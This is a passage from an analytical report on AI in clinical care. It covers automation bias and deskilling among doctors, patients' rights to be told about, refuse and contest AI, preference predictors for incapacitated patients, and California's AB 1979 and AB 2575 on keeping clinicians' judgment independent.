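Case-by-case warnings had a more encouraging result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The group with warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

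The score covers good and bad advice together, so any harm from doubting good advice was smaller than the benefit. But the physicians may have deferred to three more models instead of judging for themselves. The approach would also fail if all the models made the same mistake, which is more likely with natural errors than with errors that researchers insert into one model's answer.

Saadeh and colleagues describe two other remedies. In a 2023 crossover trial, automation bias was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. The researchers proposed suppressing the AI's output and reported that this reduced errors. In a study of electrocardiograms, a wrong automated diagnosis made readers less accurate, and the researchers recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one.

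All the clinicians interviewed in the 2023 study denied that the AI had misled them. This casts doubt on reassurance from surveys and interviews, including the German physicians' expectation that they would lose no autonomy. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors judge independently needs to look at their decisions. It could insert test cases with known answers into training sessions and give each doctor the results, including the correct AI outputs that the doctor rejected.

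### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a system for years may become less able to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports on a study in a *Lancet* journal that compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

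The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how doctors performed without AI, not how well they corrected its mistakes. A hospital would notice weaker unaided performance when its software failed or a doctor moved to a clinic without it. Weaker correction would be harder to notice, because if the software missed an adenoma, a doctor with weaker skills would be more likely to miss it too, and nobody would record a disagreement.

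Emanuel and his co-authors cite loss of skill as one reason doctors may add less to AI over time. Loss of skill is also a reason not to rely on those doctors as a safeguard. A hospital could require doctors to do some procedures without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, but the Polish study did not test whether regular practice without AI would preserve their skill.

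## What can patients know, choose and refuse when AI shapes their care?

Doctors often miss an AI system's errors, so patients have a reason to find out whether one influenced the advice they receive. Some patients will also want to refuse the use of AI in their care, which they can do only if someone tells them about it.

### Does consent require telling patients about AI?

The main argument for telling patients when AI is used in their care is that they cannot question or refuse something they do not know about. The software may also have its own risks, for example if its developers had little data on people like the patient.

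The argument against requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI is that they have never listed everything behind their advice. A recommendation may draw on a textbook, a lecture and a conversation with a colleague, but the patient hears only about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded that American law does not generally require doctors to reveal that AI helped them form a recommendation. He allowed for possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks, when the system is especially opaque or plays an unusually large part in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs.

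In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, Joshua Hatherley (2025) argues that clinicians have no general moral duty to disclose this. He finds the arguments from risk, patients' rights, the importance of the information and autonomy unconvincing. He also warns that compulsory disclosure could harm patients, because hospitals and developers might use it to avoid responsibility when a system is used badly.

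That warning is a good reason not to treat a notice as a waiver, but a law could require notice without releasing anyone from responsibility. The comparison with textbooks is harder to answer, although it weakens as software takes over more of the judgment. A doctor can defend advice she learned from a textbook, but if she passes on a number she cannot check, she is asking the patient to trust the software. The patient then needs to know how much the advice depends on the system, how well the system works for similar people and whether the doctor agrees with it. Dr Parker should tell her patient that PE-TER recommended a full dose, because the disagreement is relevant to the choice, but she need not mention software that only filed the scan.

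Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, reach a similar view of American law on tools that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Consent law typically covers treatments and procedures, and a note-taking tool is probably neither. They think the ethical duty to inform patients is likely broader. They add that doctors with no legal duty to explain a tool have less reason to learn about its risks, such as transcription errors for patients with strong accents. These doctors may then be unable to answer a patient's questions.

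Telling patients more does not always help them. Zhang expects some doctors to list every conceivable risk of AI to protect themselves, which would make patients anxious and turn disclosure into a formality. Someone who comes in with a broken hip may also not want to hear a program's estimate of their chance of dying, so the doctor can ask before giving it. *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* reports that health professionals disagreed about sharing AI-based information with patients, and argues that patients have a right to decide whether to receive it.

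### Laws that require notice

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a healthcare provider uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Gerke and Simon note that this requirement does not apply if a physician reads and reviews the message first. The law also does not cover AI that only advises the doctor, so it would not require anyone to mention PE-TER.

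The exception in AB 3030 rests on the assumption that a doctor's review makes notice unnecessary. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, cite a study that casts doubt on this. Primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half failed to find and correct all the errors, and 35% to 45% submitted erroneous drafts unedited. Under AB 3030, a patient could have received such a message without being told that AI had drafted it, even though the doctor's review had missed errors.

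Since September 2025, a broader rule in Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to help with a diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record. The rule leaves open how much patients should learn about the system's accuracy or its part in the decision. Federal rules require developers of certain predictive software in certified health records to provide information about how it works, but Gerke and Simon explain that this duty typically does not extend to physicians.

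Under Chinese law, according to Zhang, doctors must always explain the patient's condition and treatment, but they need explicit consent only for surgery and for "special" examinations and treatments, including those that are risky, experimental or very expensive. Zhang would also require doctors to tell patients more when the software plays a larger part in the decision. This fits the reasons for disclosure better than a single rule for all AI. A hospital would still have to judge how much influence a system has, because a tool classed as advisory may in practice determine most decisions.

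### The right to refuse

A patient who knows about AI may still find it hard to refuse its use. Gerke and Simon discuss an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. XY does not want an audio recording of this, so XY does not consent to the clinic's AI note-taking tool. The consent form promises that refusing will not affect care. But at the clinic, the medical assistant says that most patients consent, and the doctor says that they now rely on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and never asks about the drugs.

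Nobody overruled XY, but the staff treated consent as normal and left XY to justify refusing, at the start of a relationship with a doctor whose goodwill XY needed. Gerke and Simon add that this kind of pressure most affects patients who have low health literacy, come from cultures that value deference to authority, or cannot easily find another doctor.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI on three grounds in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). The first is that patients may not want software to disturb the doctor's role in helping them form preferences and act on them. The second is that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and the third is that patients may have reasonable concerns about how AI will affect society. On this last ground, a patient could turn down a system that would benefit her personally,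 just as competent patients can already refuse a beneficial operation for reasons unrelated to their health.

Refusing AI often means asking for something else, which patients have no general right to demand. If a woman refuses to let software read her mammogram and wants a second radiologist to read it instead, she is asking the hospital for a service that takes the radiologist's time away from other patients. It would be unfair to provide that service only to people confident enough to insist. She may also get a less accurate reading, especially if the radiologists have lost skill through years of working with AI.

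These objections count against a right to an equally good service without AI. They are much weaker against a patient's right to refuse AI in their own care, provided the hospital explains what care remains available and how long it will take. Even this narrower right could lose much of its value as AI spreads, because once nobody at a clinic reads scans unaided, a patient there can avoid AI only by refusing the scan.

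### Contesting a result

Contesting a result usually burdens a hospital less than refusing AI does, because the hospital uses the system as normal and reconsiders a result only when a patient objects. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that patients need four kinds of information to contest a result: what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the health professionals. For example, a patient whose record wrongly describes her as a smoker can correct the mistake only if she learns that the system relied on it.

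*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups in which patients wanted to be able to dispute an algorithm's recommendation and correct its errors. Some had already found mistakes in their own medical records.

Patients also need explanations they can use. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and highlights part of the scan. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she can't explain. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are. If the 87% is reliable, the radiologist could tell the patient that about 87 of every 100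 people with this score turn out to have cancer, and that a biopsy would show whether the patient is one of them.

This helps the patient decide about the biopsy, although it does not reveal how the software reached its figure. More technical detail might make matters worse. Ankolekar cites research in which too much of it led patients to defer to the doctor, and between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. Ankolekar would therefore judge an explanation by whether patients can answer basic questions about it afterwards.

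### What European law gives a patient

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply, for instance where the person explicitly consents, but the person can then still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles add a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

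The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes most medical AI. If Dr Parker considers PE-TER's advice and then makes up her own mind, the article does not apply. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because the human oversight that should protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation.

The doctor's involvement must be real, however. Guidelines from European data protection authorities rule out token reviews and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A patient might use the same reasoning against a doctor who approves 100 outputs but reads only 20. The ruling concerned a loan, so how far it applies to medicine is uncertain.

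Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that are not solely automated, including those involving a doctor. It gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation such as a hospital bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects that person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

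But Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In healthcare, these include deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting health insurance prices and triaging emergency patients. A different part of the Act covers software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, which would normally include a program for reading lung scans. Ankolekar therefore overstates the Act's scope in treating it as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations in general. Article 86 also gives no right to refuse the system or to have the decision changed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028.

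### What patients say and what they choose

Richardson and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 participants at the Mayo Clinic between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants were generally enthusiastic about AI, but most felt strongly that it should not act on its own in a clinical setting. They expected doctors to check its work and wanted to be able to opt out. Some feared that insurers would pay only for treatments that an AI system supported, which would limit patients' choices even if doctors remained free to disagree.

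These views came from an unusual group. About 93% of the participants were white, and almost half had worked in healthcare or health science. None reported that AI had ever affected their care, so their views were not based on any known experience of it as patients.

Much of the later research is also about attitudes. Giorgetti and colleagues reviewed 78 studies of AI and shared decision-making (66 in their abstract). Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies that mostly recorded what doctors and patients thought, and only six were experiments. In one of the studies, people who had undergone bowel surgery saw predictive software in the operating theatre as an adviser rather than a leader, and wanted surgeons to be free to depart from its advice.

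People's choices depend partly on how the options are presented. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson and colleagues asked 2,675 Americans to imagine choosing between a specialist and an AI clinic. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic. Saying that the AI had proved more accurate raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. The odds rose by 25% when the family doctor nudged people towards AI by presenting it as the established and easy choice.

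People have good reason to respond to evidence of accuracy, but the nudge is more troubling because it contained no medical information about the patient. *Ethical challenges to patient autonomy in the era of artificial intelligence* (Mohammadnejad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, raises a similar concern about software that steers patients by how it orders and frames their options. A hospital that reports a high rate of consent to AI should therefore report how its staff asked for it. The experiment by Robertson and colleagues involved imaginary choices, and people who are ill, in a hurry and facing their own doctor may behave more like XY.

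### Patients who bring their own chatbot

Patients can now consult AI without a doctor. This can improve their bargaining position, because a patient who has learned about an alternative can ask why the doctor did not mention it, but it does not change their authority over decisions. Dullabh and colleagues describe a study of knee replacement in which patients saw generative AI as another source of information that could help them understand their own risks and choose according to their values.

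Some of this information used to be hard to get without a doctor. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) describes using language models to estimate how long individual cancer patients will live. A patient could ask a chatbot for such an estimate before deciding whether to retire or start another round of chemotherapy. But accuracy varied by cancer type and institution, and according to the paper, poorly explained estimates could cause psychological harm. An insurer could also use the estimate to deny care to the patient.

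More information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,298 people. Participants read medical scenarios, tried to name the likely conditions and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some had help from one of three language models, while others used whatever source they normally would.

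On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap shows that a model's test scores alone are a poor guide to how well patients will do with it. Users have to give the chatbot the right details and then recognise which of its suggestions matters.

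Dullabh and colleagues add that patients may mistake a chatbot's confident tone for accuracy, and that people with little experience of digital health information may feel disempowered. Personalised chatbots may also reinforce what users already believe. A patient who fears a drug and keeps asking about its dangers could arrive at the clinic more convinced that it is dangerous but less well informed.

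Good advice also has to respond to the patient's priorities. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this in four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model receives the same clinical case, either with one of 12 stated preferences, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or with none. The researchers record whether the model acknowledges the preference and, separately, how aggressive a treatment it recommends. Both measures are necessary because a chatbot can repeat a patient's wishes and still recommend the treatment it would have recommended without them. Patients can run a similar check by asking the question again with the opposite preference.

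### Deciding for patients who cannot choose

Some patients are unconscious or too ill to decide, and most people have not left written instructions. In many countries, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them and should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen in the circumstances. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. The main alternative is to choose what is best for the patient's overall welfare.

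*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

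Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right in about 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median accuracy of 71%, but includes a study in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences earlier.

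Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that uses no personal knowledge of the patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, though these cases were probably easier than average.

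Equally accurate predictions can differ greatly in whom their mistakes harm. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of Americans would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose 400 patients are in this position, 300 of them would refuse treatment, and relatives guess correctly for 75% of those who would refuse and 75% of those who would not.

| Who predicts | Correct among the 300 who would refuse | Correct among the 100 who would want treatment | Total correct |
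|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Relatives | 225 | 75 | 300 |

If doctors followed the rule, all 100 patients with the minority preference would die against their wishes. If doctors followed the relatives, 25 patients would die against their wishes and 75 would be kept alive against theirs. Anyone choosing between the two methods has to decide which mistake is worse, because the accuracy figure does not measure that.

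Some groups may also be overrepresented in the minority. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A predictor that ignores ethnicity may get these patients' wishes wrong more often, while one that uses it will infer a person's wishes partly from their ethnic group.

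### Predictors based on similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller proposal in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations and record their age, education, religion, attitudes and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would have chosen.

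More than a decade later, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported a machine-learning version. Researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in a medical record, and a third from richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best was 70.6% accurate, so it was still wrong for nearly three people in ten. The study tested only one question, and its participants were well enough to answer a survey.

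### Predictors based on the patient's own words

Critics of these predictors object that even an accurate guess based on demographics ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about one person. This material could include emails, medical records, past treatment decisions, questionnaires and, with permission, recorded conversations with doctors. In S's case, the model might predict from her writing that she would want to continue feeding, even if most women like her would not. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

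*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends personalised prediction against its critics, but acknowledges that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a full prototype. Several objections concern accuracy. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and the model may fall back on common views in its original training data when a patient's own view is unusual. The paper replies that better training and testing could reduce both problems, and that relatives are also sensitive to wording. This is reasonable, but the second problem is most serious for patients with unusual preferences, whom a personalised predictor is supposed to help.

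To show what may be possible, Earp and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had language models answer survey questions in their place. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

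The comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, while the 68% is how often surrogates are right. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at 60% to 80%. Even at 80%, a model that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), the same as surrogates. Unstable preferences also limit how well researchers can validate any predictor, since they test it against people's stated answers.

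*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions the purpose of personalised predictors (P4s) and proposes a different AI tool. A predictor may help least when families need it most. Her family could read anything S had written clearly about artificial feeding, but without that, the model's prediction would be a guess based on her shopping, her jokes and her views on other subjects.

A model could still be useful for finding evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine one that locates an old email from a man to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke. The man wrote that this saddened him and that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. His family could read the email, consider when and why he wrote it, and decide how much weight it deserves. They could not examine a bare prediction of 82% in the same way.

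Researchers also disagree about what to predict. Earp and colleagues agree with the critic Schwan that a predictor should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, rather than the choice the patient would have made. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles would have led them to refuse a drip. Treating that person while they are unconscious seems sensible, since they will not feel the fear. But others could use the same reasoning to set aside any refusal they regard as irrational. Doctors must respect even unwise choices while patients have capacity, and a predictor with this target could leave patients less protected once they lose capacity.

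Some critics would rather spend the money on helping people write advance instructions. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort to do this have had limited success. They also mention a proposal to combine the two approaches, in which the model drafts a person's instructions and the person corrects them while still able to. This seems the most promising use, because the person can reject bad guesses and the final instructions are their own decision rather than a prediction.

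### Who should use the prediction?

Even an accurate predictor of patients' preferences would have only epistemic authority, so somebody would still have to decide. Shalowitz and colleagues describe options ranging from giving the family the prediction as extra information to letting it replace the family altogether. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of using a predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

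Not all patients want their families to decide for them. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* found that 33.9% of respondents who had not named a surrogate, and 21.8% of those who had, wanted their doctors to make treatment decisions for them. Many of those who preferred their family said that loved ones knew what they would want, but the accuracy studies cast doubt on this. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found that no single goal was the priority for a clear majority of patients. A doctor helping someone prepare for incapacity should therefore ask who ought to decide, and how, as well as which treatments the person would accept.

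A prediction would be most tempting in a case like S's, where the husband and parents cannot agree. Earp and colleagues want predictors to be optional for families unless the patient is known to have wanted one used, and they want people to remain responsible for the decision. But if the model's prediction supported the husband, the parents would probably need stronger evidence than before to be heard. Some critics therefore argue that a predictor used to settle family disputes should be demonstrably more accurate than surrogates. The Swiss models met that standard against partners on one question, but no personalised language model has yet met it for incapacitated patients.

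## How can authority be written into rules and workflows?

Many rules on medical AI require a clinician to stay in control but do not say what that involves. A policy that "a doctor reviews every recommendation" fits a doctor who spends ten minutes on each case and also one who clicks through a list. Funer and Wiesing's conditions of information, competence and voluntariness describe what the doctor needs, but a rule also has to say who must provide it. A complete specification covers at least seven points, which Dr Parker's hospital might settle like this for PE-TER:

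1. *Who decides.* The treating physician decides whether to offer anticoagulants, and the patient decides whether to take them.
2. *Which decision.* Starting the drug, choosing the dose and stopping it are separate decisions. A policy on starting does not cover the other two.
3. *Before or after it takes effect.* The physician approves the first dose before anyone gives it, because a review the next morning cannot undo a bleed.
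4. *Information and time.* The physician sees the risk estimates, the data behind them and the system's known weaknesses, and has enough time to compare them with the patient's history.
5. *Power to override.* The physician can enter a different order without asking a manager, and the software accepts it.
6. *Protection from retaliation.* The hospital does not punish a physician for a careful override, although it can still act on poor care.
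7. *Record.* The hospital keeps the system's output, the physician's own view, the final decision and the reasons for it.

Most laws and policies cover only some of these points, and a small change of wording can decide which ones.

### California's AB 1979, draft by draft

AB 1979 is a California bill by Assemblymember Mia Bonta. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), a page in the news organisation's legislation database, gives the signed text and a summary of each draft.

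The March draft barred hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. The California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, argued in its fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), that this would keep decisions about patient care with licensed professionals. Taken literally, the ban would have covered PE-TER even if Dr Parker made every decision herself, because choosing a treatment requires judgment. In a letter of 26 March, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, citing the use of AI to detect cancer early and to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating.

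The Assembly's health committee, which Bonta chairs, considered the bill on 7 April. Two days later a new draft barred AI only from replacing professional judgment. The new wording allowed AI to give advice but left unclear when advice becomes replacement. If a doctor accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations, the system may have replaced her judgment, or she may have agreed with it.

The "replace" wording also met significant opposition, according to the Medical Board of California, and legislators removed it in response. The board listed hospitals, health insurers, the electronic records company Epic and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, among the opponents. The 23 April draft required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving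 a decision based on it. It defined clinical decisions broadly, including educating patients and handing them over to another professional. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

The first requirement was weak for the same reason as the word "solely" in European data protection law: a doctor who looks at the patient's age before accepting a recommendation has arguably relied on something besides the output. The second was much stronger because it required the doctor to use her judgment every time. But it was hard for a hospital to guarantee, since clinicians affected by automation bias may sincerely believe they judged for themselves.

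In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a hospital association notice dated 19 May, Farouk (2026) asked Assembly members to vote against the bill. The bill had required that a professional "exercises" independent judgment, but a later draft required only that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" it. By 2 July the bill no longer banned decisions based solely on an AI output, and it required hospitals only to take "reasonable steps". The July text added a ban on AI independently performing clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people.

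These changes reduced the opposition. The Medical Board of California was neutral on the July text and no longer listed the California Medical Association as an opponent. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026). The Medical Board still listed the California Hospital Association as an opponent, but legislators then narrowed the definition of covered software and exempted tasks such as booking appointments. The association ended up neutral, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

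### What the signed law protects

The signed text keeps the July wording on judgment. When a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, the hospital, clinic or practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The organization also may not use AI to carry out a licensed clinical function independently, or to direct unlicensed staff to carry one out. For example, it could not use software to assign an unlicensed assistant a task that the law reserves for nurses. The law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) confirms these provisions and the starting date.

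Some descriptions of the law make it sound stronger. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm's summary, has the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call" and states that hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider exercises independent judgment. But if a doctor has the time, information and permission to disagree and still accepts every recommendation unread, the hospital may have done all that the law requires.

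The weaker wording has one advantage, which is that a regulator can check how many cases a doctor had, what the screen displayed and whether the software accepted a different order, though not whether she thought independently. A hospital also controls those three conditions. But the law doesn't list them. It sets no minimum time, does not specify what a doctor must see, and requires no record of her view. Regulators or courts will have to work out what "reasonable steps" means once the law is in force.

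A companion law, SB 503, fills part of the information gap. Holland & Knight explain that from January 2027 developers must give hospitals and other users documents on a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. The doctor on duty may still never see these documents.

Enforcement is also uneven. AB 1979 places its main duty on institutions and practices, but the only violations it expressly assigns to the medical boards are those by physicians. Licensing boards can also seek a court order against conduct that amounts to practising without a licence. The signed text omits the April draft's $2,500 penalty and names no specific penalty for a hospital that gives its doctors too little time, though it leaves other legal remedies open.

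The ban on independent AI decisions is easier to apply, but it partly repeats existing law. California already allowed only licensed humans to practise medicine, which includes diagnosis and treatment. The ban's reach therefore depends on which tasks other laws reserve for professionals.

### AB 2575 and protection for those who override

A nurse who can legally override an alert may not do so if she expects to lose her job for it. AB 2575, a California bill by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, tried to address this. Ortega introduced it after hearing concerns about AI from healthcare workers, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill.

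Early drafts of AB 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override a system. The March draft covered overrides that were appropriate for the patient (Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026), and a later draft narrowed this to overrides necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The draft of 18 June dropped the notice requirement and instead let staff request a list of the systems in use and a summary of each one's purpose, limitations and validation (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026).

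Legislators also removed that provision before the bill passed. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), from a legislative tracking service, still mentions the override notice in its summary, but the final text does not contain it. For clinicians, the bill kept a statement of public policy that they should be free to use their professional judgment, and a ban on employers retaliating against a worker solely for overriding a system's output or relying on it. The worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

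Under the bill, workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except for any policy that required them to accept a system's output. Without this exception, a hospital could have used its policies to make workers defer to the system.

A coalition of physicians' groups, hospitals, insurers and life science companies opposed the bill. In an August letter, the California Hospital Association and its allies objected that it would give workers unrestrained authority to override a system without review or supervision. The final text does not support this objection, since a hospital could still have reviewed a nurse's overrides and acted if her care was poor.

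Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report two reasons: the "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical, and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

The first objection is sound. Suppose a nurse overrides a sepsis alert she believes is wrong, and her manager dismisses her a week later, citing the override and two late arrivals. Under a rule that protects her only if the override was the sole reason, she would probably lose, even if the hospital had never dismissed anyone for lateness. A test of whether the override was a substantial reason would protect her better.

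The bill's drafters tried to prevent the second problem by not requiring the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claims that it dismissed the nurse for dangerous care, the commissioner can hardly tell whether this is a pretext without some view of the care. The legislature could have an independent clinical reviewer decide whether the care met the standard and leave the employer's motive to the commissioner.

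After the veto, AB 1979 offers clinicians some indirect help, since a hospital that punishes every override has arguably not preserved their ability to judge independently. From July 2027, another new law, SB 947, will bar employers, including hospitals, from disciplining staff on the basis of software output alone. A person will have to corroborate the output with other evidence. If a program flagged Dr Parker for overriding PE-TER too often, her manager would need other evidence before disciplining her.

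### Designing software that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

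Together these articles cover information, the power to override and part of the record in more detail than AB 1979. They don't set a minimum time for review or expressly protect a doctor who overrides a system. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of automation bias is a limited remedy. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such requirement for medical treatment.

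Hospitals will also have to wait for these protections, which have been postponed to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to PE-TER.

In the United States, federal law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The FDA says developers should describe in plain language the software's intended patients, the data it needs and how they developed and tested it. The output should also point out facts such as missing data. The FDA recognises that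 professionals may not have time for such a review when a decision is urgent.

PE-TER would not qualify if it analysed the CT scan itself, because the exemption excludes software that processes medical images. A program that used only the written record might qualify. The guidance concerns what the developer intends and provides, so it can't establish that Dr Parker read any of what the developer provided.

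The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable when there is only one sensible treatment, but the developer has to decide when that is so. For Dr Parker's patient, monitoring was a reasonable alternative that a single recommendation would have hidden.

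### Therapy, professional policy and insurance

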